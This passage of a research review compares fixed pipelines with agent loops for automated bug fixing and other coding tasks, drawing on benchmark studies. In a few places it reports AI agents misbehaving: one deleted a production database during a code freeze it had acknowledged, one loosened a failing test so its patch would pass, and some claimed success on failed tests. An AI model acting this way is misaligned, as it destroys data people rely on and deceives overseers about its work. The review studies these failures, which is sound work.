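An agent loop can go back and fix an error without any gate telling it to. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, adapts the multiplication to this case. Suppose that the system flags a share *c* of its wrong steps and fixes a share *x* of those. It also flags a share *f* of its right steps and breaks a share *b* of those while "correcting" them. Each step then succeeds with probability

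```
p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cx
```

Checking helps only if (1 − *p*)*cx* is greater than *pfb*. A good model already gets most steps right, so even rare false alarms can do more harm than the repairs do good.

Dastidar, whose company sells the system under study, estimated a catch rate of 0.20 and a fix rate of 0.75 on spreadsheet tasks, and saw no damage from false alarms. Those rates would raise our 20-step job's chance of success from 36% to 42%. If the system also flagged 5% of its correct steps and broke a fifth of those it flagged, the chance would fall to 34%, and it would be better not to check.

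To match the pipeline with the good gate, a loop has to repair about 78% of its own errors without breaking anything. A coding agent may be able to reach that rate because it can run the same tests that a pipeline would use as a gate, but it has to run them and act on the results. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that applies control theory to agents, describes "feedback blindness", in which an agent receives a test failure and then carries on with its old plan. A gate stops the work from advancing after such a failure, although it can't make the model understand what went wrong.

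So the arithmetic is mostly a case for compulsory checks, and a harness can impose those on a loop. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, makes a case for fixing the order as well. Wei has three complaints about loops:

- The model has to remember which steps depend on which.
- Nothing limits how often it retries.
- It can rewrite its plan halfway through without leaving a record of the old one.

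A harness could fix the last two problems with a counter and a log. Only the first calls for a fixed order, and only for the steps that depend on each other. Knowing the dependencies in advance also lets a controller run independent steps at the same time. In Wei's worked example, a bug fix takes six rounds instead of eleven turns, assuming the planner finds every dependency and the model makes no mistakes. Wei didn't build or test the design.

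### Inspecting the process as well as the result

Stages also let people inspect the work before the pipeline finishes. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation then working on AI for literature reviews, makes the general case for this. It distinguishes between optimising a system for its final results and trusting it because people understand what each part does. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before anyone had seen it work, because they understood its modules and deployment plan well.

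Ought gives two reasons to supervise a system's process rather than its results. People can supervise the process even when results arrive late or never, as with forecasts for the next few decades. Doing so also avoids rewarding a system for gaming the measure of success. The first reason is weaker in software than in forecasting, because tests give quick results for much of software. It still applies to things that tests measure badly, such as whether the customer wanted a feature or whether the next programmer will be able to change the code.

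The argument for a fixed sequence assumes that someone can break the job into pieces that make sense on their own, and that a reviewer can judge each piece without seeing the final result. A bug ticket often meets both conditions, but a redesign may not if the team has to write half of the code before it can tell whether the plan is any good.

Most of the literature on process-based supervision is about training. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model for scoring solutions was much more reliable when trained with feedback on each step, but OpenAI didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, the idea is now also called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). A delivery pipeline, by contrast, supervises the process only while the system runs, and its models may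 have been trained entirely on outcomes, such as whether tests passed. Ought places Eric Drexler's picture of AI services in the same middle ground between process-based and outcome-based systems, since each service has a clear role but learns from results.

A readable document may also fail to show what produced the result. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi. One part of it looks like a model of the game, but training adjusted all the parts together to win, so that part need not represent the game in a way a person could interpret. Similarly, a coding model could write a sensible plan and then produce a patch for reasons that aren't in the plan.

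How much this matters depends on the document. The maintainer in the mug example can judge a failing test, and check the claim that the receipt rounds each mug by reading the receipt code, without knowing how the model reached either. A paragraph on why the model preferred one design to another is harder to check and deserves less trust. Starting each stage with a fresh context helps because the document is then one of the few things that can influence the next stage. But the next model still sees the ticket and the repository, and may ignore the plan. A team could test for this by altering the plan and seeing whether the patch changes. None of this helps if the reviewer approves documents without reading them.

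Ought also expected constant pressure to optimize for outcomes. A team can nearly always improve an overall score by tuning every component to that score, but the components then gradually lose their separate meaning. If a team adjusts every prompt in its pipeline to raise the resolution rate, its specifications may end up helping the next model but giving a reviewer very little information.

### The designer's guess

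A designer who fixes the order of the stages has to guess what a task needs before seeing it. Wang, Yang and colleagues describe this problem with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from the 1950s. Under this law, a controller with fewer distinct responses than there are kinds of disturbance can't deal with all of them. If tickets come in sixteen kinds that each need different handling, and the pipeline has four routes, each route must handle an average of four kinds.

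The law doesn't show that the loss is large. Three of the sixteen kinds may account for nearly all the tickets, and a loop inside a stage adds many possible responses, as does a person who steps in when the retries run out. Wang, Yang and colleagues add that a large set of options has a drawback, because the agent has to choose among them. They recommend a small set for routine work and the full set only when the small one fails.

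A designer who doesn't know the right order of steps can constrain the results instead. Ju (2026), in *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers*, had Codex and Claude Code speed up a program that finds neighbouring points in particle-physics data. The instructions included tests for exact results and rules for accepting a change, but left the choice and order of the changes to the agents. The final program was 1.58 times as fast as the original when called through its public interface. Several ideas made the program slower. A second run from the halfway point tried a different series of ideas and produced an even faster program. Either series would have been hard to write into a pipeline beforehand.

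This freedom made the tests more important, but the original tests missed a fault in Claude Code's fastest version, which got some points wrong near the edge of the search radius. Codex found and repaired the fault in a later audit, and the repair made the code slightly slower. Ju describes one project with no comparison group, so the case shows that the approach can work but not that it works better than a fixed order.

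Another weakness of a fixed order is that early mistakes carry into later stages. Suppose a model writes the right specification 70% of the time, and the gate accepts 80% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones. Only 73% of accepted specifications are then correct. Later gates that compare the code with the specification can't raise that share, and when the specification is wrong, they will reject code that does what the user wanted. Agentless has a similar weakness because it chooses where to edit before it writes a patch.

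Wei excludes the obvious remedy, a path back to the earlier stage, to keep the plan fixed and the number of attempts bounded. Instead, the system must try repairs that use fewer resources before it issues a whole new plan. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that returns can be safe if one limit covers the whole job, like the minimal controller's limit of two. With a separate limit for each stage, two stages could keep resetting each other's limits forever.

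*On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a forum post, raises the more radical objection that if an agent's risk of failure falls as it works, handing each part of a job to a fresh agent returns the risk to its highest point, and one agent that retries would do better. This follows only if agents become more reliable by working on the task. If the risk falls because hard jobs fail early, a fresh agent is no worse than the old one, and we can't tell from Ord's curve alone which explanation is right. The objection also doesn't account for the gates between the parts.

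### The bitter lesson and its limits

The longest-running objection is that better models will make the structure obsolete. It comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay on seventy years of AI research. Sutton argues that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but later held back progress, and that general methods using more computation eventually did better. In chess, massive search beat programs based on human strategy, and the same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech and vision, statistical methods and then deep learning replaced rules about phonemes and edges. Ought favours process but conceded that vision and language have the same history.

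Critics of pipelines argue that an instruction to specify, locate, patch and validate in that order is a human theory of how to fix bugs, and that a strong enough model may have a better one and may need fewer steps. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 linked maths problems. It solved 65 of 70 chains in a single call, and 70 of 70 when the harness presented one problem at a time and checked each answer. The model read about two and a half times as much text when working through the problems one at a time. The difference of five chains might be luck, and even if it's real, the single-call result left little room for improvement.

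The gate formula also gives a smaller benefit for stronger models. At *p* = 0.999, twenty steps succeed 98.0% of the time without gates and 99.6% with the good gate, so the gain falls from 44 percentage points to less than two. But people give stronger models longer jobs. At the same *p*, a job of 1,000 steps without gates succeeds 37% of the time, about as often as the weaker model completes twenty.

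I think Sutton's lesson is a much stronger argument against prescribing the order of work than against checking the work. Chess programs could search through millions of positions because they had a way to score them. A good test suite gives a coding agent a similar way to score its attempts, so the agent can use more computation by making more of them. Sutton's lesson is also about the long run, and he accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short run. A team that defines its stages in a text file can delete them when a better model arrives.

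Some constraints have nothing to do with the model's skill. Requiring an agent to list the files before editing is meant to improve its work, while requiring a person's approval before it deletes the production database protects the people who depend on that database. Wang, Yang and colleagues put safety ahead of performance for this reason and recommend human approval before high-risk actions. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a case from July 2025 in which an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze. The agent had acknowledged the instruction not to touch production, but nothing in the software enforced the freeze, so a better programmer with the same access could have done the same damage.

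This reply is right, but it justifies only restricted credentials, protected files and an approval before release. A team can apply all three to an agent loop with no fixed sequence, and none of them requires the model to write a specification before it looks for the bug.

### What the arguments predict

The arguments lead to different expectations about experiments and working systems:

- If compounding error is the main problem, gates should help most on long jobs and with weaker models. A loop that has to pass the same gates should do about as well as a pipeline. If the pipeline still wins at the same cost, the order itself must be doing some of the work.
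- Strong gates should help much more than weak ones. Most of the benefit of retries should come within two or three attempts, and if models repeat their mistakes, work accepted after many rejections should be unusually bad.
- If intermediate documents improve oversight, reviewers should catch misunderstandings in a specification that they would miss in the finished patch. Changing the specification should also change the patch.
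- If the designer's guess is the weak point, pipelines should do well on uniform bug tickets and badly on varied or exploratory work. Their failures should start in the early stages, and a path back should recover some of them.
- If the bitter lesson applies, a pipeline's lead over a loop should shrink or reverse when both switch to a newer model. Limits on access should keep preventing harm even then.
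- If over-autonomy is the main way coding agents fail, failure records should contain more cases of it than of plain faulty code. Permissions and approvals should then prevent more failures than better tests do.

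## Controlled comparisons of pipelines and agent loops

Researchers comparing pipelines with agent loops have given both the same model and tasks more often than the same budget, and the two designs usually also differ in their tools and checks. Several comparisons use the same pipeline, Agentless, so their results depend on how it works and which of its parts the researchers enabled.

### How Agentless works

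In *AGENTLESS*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested whether repairing bugs required an autonomous agent. They complained that the agents of the time misused their tools, took 30 or 40 turns that were hard to debug, and tended to build on their own mistakes. In Agentless, a hard-coded program runs three phases (locate, repair and validate), and the model answers one narrow question at a time.

Locating the fault takes three steps. First, the model reads the issue and the repository's file tree, then lists the files it suspects. A separate search scores each piece of code by its similarity to the issue's text, and the program merges the two lists and keeps the top three files. The model next gets a skeleton of each file, showing class and function names but not their contents, and picks the classes and functions worth reading. Finally, it reads those in full and names the lines or functions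 to edit. The program repeats this last step to get four sets of locations, since any one set may be wrong.

For the repair, the model receives the code at each location with ten lines on either side and writes ten patches for each of the four sets. Each patch contains a snippet to find and its replacement, so the model doesn't have to rewrite whole files.

The validation phase selects one of these forty patches. The model writes tests that try to reproduce the bug. The program runs them on the unchanged code, discards any that don't show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest. It also finds the existing tests that pass before the change, and the model removes any that a correct fix might have to break. The program then runs the new test on the patches that break the fewest of the remaining tests. From those that pass, it submits the most common patch, ignoring differences in spacing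 and comments.

Agentless never sends work back to an earlier phase or asks a person to step in. If no patch passes the new test, the program drops that test and still chooses a patch by vote. Validation therefore only selects among patches the model has already written, so it can't stop a bad submission when all forty are bad.

The scores for Agentless come from two versions of the paper. The program in the first version, from July 2024, had no generated tests and resolved 82 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (27.3%) with GPT-4o, at an average cost of $0.34 per issue. The October version added the generated tests and the similarity search, among other changes, and resolved 96 tasks (32.0%) at $0.70 per issue. It also resolved 194 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (38.8%). Each version had the best score of any open-source system on SWE-bench Lite when it came out, but these scores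 are now mainly of historical interest.

The record of where the pipeline lost the right answer has aged better. For 81.7% of issues, the list of files left after the file step included every file the developers had changed. The selection covered the right code for 58.3% of issues after the skeleton step, and each of the four final sets of locations did so for about 49%. In exchange, this narrowing reduced the code shown to the model from about 3,400 lines to about 200. Some bugs can be fixed in more than one place, so the pipeline can sometimes produce a working fix even when it misses the code the developers changed.

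The validation phase made a large difference even though many of the generated tests were wrong. Agentless resolved 77 tasks with voting alone, 81 when it also used the existing tests, and 96 when it added the generated tests. The model wrote a test that reproduced the bug for 213 issues, but the developers' own fix passed only 94 of these tests, so more than half would have rejected a correct patch. They probably did little harm because patches had to do well on the existing tests first, and because the program ignored any test that no patch passed. Perfect selection from the same forty patches per task would have resolved 126 tasks, so the tests gained 19 of a possible 49 extra tasks.

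### Which design resolves more issues

With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 38.8% of SWE-bench Verified, against 23.2% for the SWE-agent loop, and cost $0.70 per issue on SWE-bench Lite, against $2.53. However, Xia and colleagues took the figures for rival systems from leaderboards and other papers rather than running those systems themselves. Some commercial systems scored higher than Agentless on SWE-bench Lite, up to 43%, but their owners kept the code private and many didn't name the model.

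The pipeline's lead soon disappeared. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the pipeline Agentless 1.5 with two agent loops on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all three. OpenHands, an open-source loop, resolved 265 tasks (53.0%), Agentless 254 (50.8%) and Tools Claude, a simpler loop from Anthropic, 245 (49.0%).

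These differences are too small to rank the designs. Agentless resolved 30 tasks that neither loop did, so OpenHands must have resolved at least 41 that Agentless missed, and a split of 41 to 30 could easily be due to chance. The two loops, which used the same model and similar tools, also differed more from each other than either did from Agentless. Liu and colleagues used results that the tools' builders had submitted to the public leaderboard, so each tool was presumably tuned separately, and there was no common budget.

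Much of the loops' catching up seems to have come from better loop design, although the bitter lesson would predict that it came from the improved model. In the results that Xia and colleagues collected, SWE-agent scored only 33.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Switching to that model raised SWE-agent's score by about 10 points and Agentless's by 12, so the pipeline's lead over this loop didn't shrink. The comparison is rough, since SWE-agent may have used an earlier release of the model.

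In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran the systems themselves, pairing six harnesses with three open-weight models small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor. Each pair attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified once, for 1,800 runs in total. Four of the harnesses are loops. A fifth, AutoCodeRover, lets the model direct its own search through the codebase, but fixed code controls when it moves from searching to patching. The sixth is Agentless.

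The table shows the number of tasks resolved and, in brackets, the millions of tokens (units of text that a model reads and writes) used per resolved task.

| Harness | Who picks the next step | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | The model | 61 (26.3) | 51 (6.9) | 44 (6.9) |
| OpenHands | The model | 63 (15.6) | 42 (5.1) | 54 (4.3) |
| mini-SWE-agent | The model | 57 (9.5) | 49 (6.2) | 22 (9.9) |
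| SWE-agent | The model | 22 (87.8) | 51 (11.0) | 31 (6.7) |
| AutoCodeRover | The model, within fixed phases | 19 (4.8) | 28 (1.2) | 27 (1.1) |
| Agentless, without validation | Fixed code | 39 (0.1) | 23 (0.2) | 17 (0.2) |

With every model, the best loop solved 24 to 37 more tasks than Agentless. But the experiment removed Agentless's validation phase. The pipeline kept its steps for locating the fault, then wrote a single patch and submitted it without running any tests, while the loops could run tests any number of times. The experiment therefore compares loops that had checks with a pipeline that had none, even though checks are the main argument for pipelines.

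In the experiments by Xia and colleagues, validation tests raised the number of resolved tasks by about a quarter, from 77 to 96. The same proportional gain would take the pipeline from 39, 23 and 17 tasks to about 49, 29 and 21, still well behind the best loops. This probably understates the loss from omitting validation, because the 77 already had the benefit of a vote among forty patches. But I'd be surprised if restoring the phase closed the whole gap for GLM-4.7-Flash or Devstral-Small. AutoCodeRover also ran without its regression tests, so its low scores are weak evidence about hybrids in general.

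The choice of loop mattered about as much as the choice between a loop and a pipeline. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands resolved 63 tasks, while SWE-agent resolved only 22, fewer than the stripped-down Agentless. With GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-agent tied for first place. A researcher who had tested SWE-agent as the only loop would have concluded that pipelines suit one of the three models and loops suit the other two.

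Training may explain part of this. Mistral developed Devstral-Small with the company behind OpenHands, and the model did much better in that harness than in any other. Qwen3-Coder-Next's training emphasised long tasks, tool use and recovery from failed commands, which Agentless doesn't require. Models trained in loops could have an unfair advantage in them, and a pipeline might do better with a model trained on its specific prompts. But Qwen3-Coder-Next had the highest score of the three in Agentless and the lowest in SWE-agent, so training in loops evidently doesn't carry over to every loop, and it doesn't make a model useless in a pipeline.

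Zhao and colleagues made only one attempt per task, so small differences mean little. During the study, they also adjusted some individual harnesses' limits to stop very long runs, and those limits weren't equivalent. A gap of 24 tasks or more is too large to be due to chance, but the study can't separate the effect of the order of the work from that of the missing tests.

### Where each design fails

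Liu and colleagues also read the records of 150 issues that at least one of the three tools had failed to resolve. Four annotators found 342 problems, sometimes several in one issue, and sorted them into problems with finding the fault, writing the repair, and testing and revising it.

Agentless tended to go wrong early, with 51.3% of its failed issues involving an error in locating the fault. This is expected of a pipeline that narrows its search three times and can't widen it again. The agent loops more often went wrong late, with problems in testing and revising in 49.1% of the issues OpenHands failed and 51.7% of those Tools Claude failed. This contrast is partly due to the designs, because the model in Agentless never receives test results and so can't have this kind of problem. Faulty repairs were the biggest obstacle for all three tools.

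In the loops' late failures, the model sometimes edited the same lines over and over with only cosmetic changes, dropped one approach for an unrelated one, or forgot what it had already changed. It also sometimes misread a failed test as a success and submitted the broken patch. The annotators attributed roughly 65% of failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the environment, such as a test suite that wouldn't start.

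The share of failures that occurred in testing and revising also rose with difficulty. For OpenHands, it went from 27% on tasks that would take a developer under fifteen minutes to 64% on those that would take over an hour. On the easy tasks, about 40% of the failures in both loops involved the early mistake of looking in the wrong place, often because the model had focused too much on a keyword or followed a bad suggestion in the issue.

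Zhao and colleagues found a similar mixture in their 1,100 unsuccessful runs:

| Type of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No progress, or budget exhausted | 386 | 35.1% |
| Wrong or incomplete fix | 362 | 32.9% |
| Too little checking before claiming success | 141 | 12.8% |
| Edited none of the right files | 129 | 11.7% |
| Breakdown between model and harness | 82 | 7.5% |

Two Claude models reviewed the runs, and each run has only one label. The models checked for a breakdown first and a lack of progress next, so a run that got stuck while editing the wrong file counts as stuck. They agreed on 784 runs, and an extra pass by one of them settled the other 316, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact shares.

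The causes of failure also differed widely between pairs, which the totals don't show. Getting stuck or running out of budget accounted for 95% of failures when SWE-agent ran Qwen3-Coder-Next, but only 32% when OpenHands ran the same model. Insufficient checking accounted for 41% of failures for Agentless with Devstral-Small, which is unsurprising since its tests had been removed.

Neither study is well suited to detecting over-autonomy. Each agent worked in a disposable copy of a repository, where it had nothing valuable to damage, and the benchmark graded only the patch. Zhao and colleagues removed any changes to tests before grading, so rewriting a test without permission did not lower an agent's score. Liu and colleagues did record such cases, including one in which the model loosened a failing Django test on the grounds that the new version would "better match real Django usage". Failures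 in real developers' sessions may be quite different.

Liu and colleagues then tried to improve the agent loop without imposing a fixed order of steps. In their Expert–Executor system, OpenHands does the work and a second agent running the same model supervises it. OpenHands must consult the supervisor at certain points, such as before it writes a fix, and the supervisor also reviews the history every 25 rounds. The supervisor's prompt lists the types of failure from the study. The system resolved 24 of 108 issues that OpenHands had previously failed to resolve.

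One of the 24 shows the appeal of reviewing a plan. The task was to pass security settings from Django to the program that connects to a PostgreSQL database. The working agent proposed sending them as command-line arguments. The program reads those settings from environment variables, so the supervisor corrected the plan before any code was written. OpenHands without the supervisor had made the same mistake in its finished patch.

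The overall result is harder to interpret, because the researchers didn't run plain OpenHands on the 108 issues a second time, and an agent that fails once will sometimes succeed on another attempt. They report that OpenHands with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet resolved only 7 of the issues, which suggests that luck doesn't account for all 24. However, they based the supervisor's prompt on a study of these same failures. The experiment also left out the issues that OpenHands had already resolved, so we don't know how often the supervisor would lead it to abandon a correct fix. By Dastidar's formula, a few such false alarms could cancel the gains.

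### What a resolved task costs

The pipeline's clearest advantage is that it uses fewer model calls and tokens. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Agentless made about four calls to the model per task, while the loops typically made between 23 and 169. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands used well over a hundred times as many tokens in total as Agentless and resolved 24 more tasks.

The missing validation phase explains only a little of this. The full version of Agentless, with its forty patches and generated tests, averaged about 78,000 tokens per issue with GPT-4o, or roughly 240,000 per resolved task. That is still a small fraction of what any of the loops used. Token counts exaggerate the difference in cost, because a loop sends much of the same text back to the model at every turn and many providers charge less for text the model has recently processed.

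Agentless has no good way to use the extra attempts that the savings could buy. Xia and colleagues found that its score levelled off at about forty patches because later patches rarely changed the result of the vote. A better gate would make the extra attempts more useful. An evenly matched experiment would give the pipeline the loop's budget and let its designers spend it on more patches, stronger tests or a way to return to the search, which none of these comparisons did.

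Loops also use a large share of their rounds on runs that fail. In the runs that Liu and colleagues examined, 80% of OpenHands's successes finished within 25 rounds, while 80% of its failures finished within 54. A strict limit of 25 rounds would have shortened many failed runs, but it would also have cut off a fifth of the successes, reducing OpenHands from 265 resolved tasks to about 212, fewer than Agentless. Liu and colleagues instead recommend tools that detect a lack of progress, or a person who steps in when the agent is clearly off track.

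Using both designs might be cheaper than using either alone. A team could send every bug to the pipeline first and use a loop only when checks reject the pipeline's patch. With perfect checks, Qwen3-Coder-Next would have needed the loop for only 61 of the 100 tasks. The token savings would be proportionally smaller, because those 61 tasks are the harder ones, where loops run longest. Poor checks would accept wrong patches from the pipeline, and those bugs would never reach the loop.

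### Separating the order of work from the tools

None of the studies of Agentless can show whether the fixed order itself helps, because the loops they used also had more tools. *HALO* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with an experiment that gave models 52 tasks in nanophotonics, the design of tiny structures that control light. The model turns a goal written in plain English into a complete design, a simulator calculates how the design would behave, and the model revises it. Each system had up to five rounds and one hour per task.

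The researchers compared a fixed workflow, a structured agent and a coding agent. The fixed workflow calls the model once per round, and fixed code then checks the design, runs the simulator and returns the results. The model describes the design by filling in a form, and it can't write simulation code. The structured agent works in a loop and can read files, keep notes and decide what to do next, but it has to use the same form and simulator. The coding agent also works in a loop, and it can write its own simulation code.

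This table gives the number of tasks completed out of 52, worked out from the published success rates.

| Model | Fixed workflow | Structured agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 34 | 35 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 37 | 43 |

The fixed workflow and the structured agent had the same interface to the simulator, so the difference in their results comes mostly from whether the order of steps was fixed or left to the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fixed workflow completed 20 more tasks than the structured agent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, there was no real difference. This is good evidence for one half of the bitter-lesson prediction, that the benefit of a fixed order should shrink as models improve.

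The other half, that the lead should eventually reverse, has weaker support. Even the strongest model here, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not benefit from choosing its own steps alone. It pulled ahead only when it could also write its own simulation code, which changed its tools rather than who set the order of steps. The coding agent's lead was five tasks, with a single run of each, so it may be partly due to luck. The coding agent also used more tokens per completed task, completing about 0.6 tasks per million tokens compared with about 2.3 for the fixed workflow.

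The failures fit this account. The fixed workflow had no errors in code or file paths because the model could not make them. Such errors caused 50 of the coding agent's 115 failures. The structured agent often lost track of its own work. In 38 of its 133 failures, the result was missing or invalid, and in another 25 it had set up the simulation incorrectly. A stronger model makes fewer of these mistakes, so a fixed workflow prevents fewer of them.

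The grading is a weak point of this study. In each run, the same model that produced the designs also wrote the script that determined whether they passed. Weak models may have written easy or faulty tests, and the scripts could differ between the three systems. Optics experts checked the written explanations of the results for consistency, which gives some reassurance but is not an independent test.

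A fixed order also suits optical design because every task follows the same cycle of proposing a design, simulating it and revising it, so the workflow's designers knew the steps in advance. Bug fixing is less regular, so I expect a fixed order to hurt strong models more there than it did in these 52 tasks, but the experiment can't confirm this.

A comparison of the same three systems on software tasks, using the latest models, would be useful. *HALO* is the only one of these studies that ran recent models from the leading laboratories both in a fixed workflow and in a loop. Zhao and colleagues included Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 as reference points on their 100 tasks, and the models resolved 68 and 70 respectively. Both ran in OpenHands, so these scores don't show how the same models would have done in Agentless.

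### Larger and longer tasks

The evidence on larger tasks is limited. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of 71 tasks where the developers' own fix had changed several files, OpenHands resolved 18 (25.3%), Agentless 13 (18.3%) and Tools Claude 8 (11.3%). They take this as a sign that rigid workflows struggle to coordinate changes across files. But Agentless, the pipeline, resolved only five fewer tasks than OpenHands and five more than Tools Claude, both of which are agent loops.

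There is firmer evidence that Agentless seldom attempts such changes. Only 6 of the 497 patches it submitted touched more than one file. It resolved 13 multi-file tasks, 12 of them by editing a single file. Some of those 12 patches may be neat solutions, and others may have passed the tests but left the rest of the code inconsistent. All three tools succeeded on between 13% and 20% of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour.

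Agentless seems to have a clearer weakness with vague issues. Xia and colleagues found that it kept up with the best commercial agents when an issue contained some clue to where the fault was, but fell behind when there was none. An agent with good search tools can use what it finds in one file to decide where to look next, whereas Agentless has to pick files by their names and by how closely their contents resemble the issue.

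*LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agent loops on 112 much longer projects, taken from open-source histories, university courses and published research. The projects are divided into more than 5,300 units of work, some of which depend on others. A unit's tests still apply after an agent completes it, so the benchmark can detect later changes that break it. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, completed 25% of the projects.

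The agents' plans left out many of the dependencies between units. Li and colleagues scored each plan against the dependencies they recovered from the project's history, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Code scored 0.71, Codex 0.67 and mini-SWE-agent 0.27. The simpler loops produced plans with one long chain of work, while Claude Code and Codex produced many parallel branches, including some that needed to wait for each other. These results support Wei's complaint that a model in a loop has to keep track of which steps depend on which, though part of the mismatch may reflect sensible alternative plans.

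The agents also did little to protect finished work. Claude Code wrote 28 tests by the researchers' count, more than any other loop but far fewer than the projects' own suites contained. It then broke about 7% of the requirements it had already met. The rate for mini-SWE-agent was only 0.2%, mainly because it had completed little that could break. A controller that reran every earlier test after each unit would have caught these regressions. The agents had access to the tests and could have rerun them, but were not required to.

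One result supports taking at least the stopping decision away from the model. When an outer loop kept Claude Opus 4.7 working on the remaining tasks after it stopped, completed projects rose from 19 to 28. Nearly every other combination of model and loop also improved. The extra work used more tokens, so this isn't evidence that outside control would complete more projects with the same number of tokens.

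Li and colleagues didn't test a pipeline, and building one for these projects would have been difficult. They could map the dependencies because the projects were already finished. A designer starting such a project would have to predict the dependencies or let a model list them, and the models' plans were missing many of them.

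## Experiments that add or remove a single constraint

Comparing whole systems, such as Agentless and OpenHands, does not show which of their differences matter. Some researchers have run narrower experiments that keep the model and tasks the same and change one constraint. Most of these changes also introduce something else, such as extra information or ready-made code.

### Limits on what the agent may edit

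Researchers at KPMG Korea tested the contracts that mark each file as editable, inspect-only, required or protected. Their pilot study, *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, used 40 maintenance tasks from one enterprise information system with more than 2,900 Java and XML files. The tasks covered eight common kinds of change, such as adding a field to a response, changing a validation rule or altering a database query.

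A Codex-based agent attempted each task twice with the same tools and repository access, once with only the written request and once with a contract as well. A second agent wrote the contracts, using prepared notes on which files usually change together and what each kind of change requires. The contracts didn't contain the expected patch or the graders' list of correct files.

One of the main measures was *edit-selection F1*, which compares the files the agent changed with the files it should have changed. It combines precision (*P*), the share of the agent's edits that were on the graders' list, with recall (*R*), the share of the list that the agent edited:

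```
F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
```

The published totals imply that the 40 tasks called for 108 edits. Without contracts, the agent made 46 of these and 56 unneeded edits, for a precision of 45% and a recall of 43%. With contracts, it made 74 of the 108 and 22 unneeded edits, for a precision of 77% and a recall of 69%.

The researchers also counted strictly acceptable patches, which had to include all the required behaviour and tests and have no blocking defect or regression risk. The table gives the results for all 40 tasks and for a subset of 21.

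| Measure | All 40, request only | All 40, with contract | Subset of 21, request only | Subset of 21, with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, averaged over tasks | 0.440 | 0.682 | 0.652 | 0.786 |
| Extra edits | 56 | 22 | 29 | 9 |
| Required behaviour present | 43% | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| Blocking defects | 52 | 26 | 19 | 11 |
| Strictly acceptable patches | 9 | 18 | 7 | 11 |

A contract also reveals roughly where to look. To check whether this explained the whole effect, the paper separately examines the 21 tasks in which both attempts changed at least one file in common. The contracts still made a difference there, most clearly in the number of extra edits. By subtraction, acceptable patches rose from two to seven on the other 19 tasks, which accounts for five of the nine additional successes. Help with finding the right files is a likely explanation for those five. Even within the subset,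 the two attempts may have read different files. The paper suggests a better test that would give both attempts the same retrieved files and vary only the labels.

The contracts may also have revealed some of the grading criteria. A patch needed certain tests to be strictly acceptable, and a contract could list a test as required even if the request never mentioned one. The number of tasks with all the required tests rose from 11 to 26, so some of the gain may have come from the agent knowing about a test requirement only when it had the contract.

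The grading was also not very rigorous. A model drafted a review of each patch and a person corrected it, but nobody ran the full test suite, and no second reviewer checked the scores. The agent made only one attempt at each task in each condition.

The contract was also only part of the agent's instructions, and nothing stopped the agent from editing a protected file. A harness that enforced the same lists might have prevented more unwanted edits, but it would also have blocked correct ones whenever a list was too narrow. Even without enforcement, narrow or incomplete lists caused some of the failures in the pilot.

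*OpenGame* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter limit on an agent that builds browser games from written descriptions. The agent copies template files and fills in designated functions, called hooks, such as the one that determines what happens when two objects collide. The template's code controls how the game loads, starts and updates. Jiang and colleagues removed this constraint and two others, one at a time, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout. They scored the games out of 100 on whether they ran, whether they looked usable and whether they matched the description.

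| System | Runs | Looks usable | Matches description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full OpenGame | 72.4 | 67.2 | 65.1 |
| Without the hooks | 62.3 | 57.6 | 53.5 |
| Without the fixed reading order | 67.8 | 61.9 | 56.5 |
| Without sorting games by their physics | 70.2 | 64.6 | 61.6 |
| Cursor, a general coding agent | 66.8 | 61.4 | 58.9 |

Removing the hooks did the most damage and left OpenGame with lower scores than Cursor running the same model, even though the rest of OpenGame's structure was still in place. This is probably because the designers built the rest around the templates, so it works badly without them. Removing a part from a system designed around it tends to exaggerate how much that part would add elsewhere.

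The templates also contain working code. When Jiang and colleagues replaced their five specialised families of templates with one general skeleton, the first score fell by 7.0 points and the last by 8.8. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from good code for each kind of game, and the experiment doesn't measure how much the restriction on editing adds.

### Stages and proof of completion

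*Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* comes closest to testing stages and gates. In it, AnalysisAgent has to install a tool that looks for faults in software, run it on an open-source project and produce real results. The benchmark has 35 pairs of tool and project.

The agent works through four stages:

1. It writes the configuration for an isolated container. It can only read and write files, because the container doesn't exist yet.
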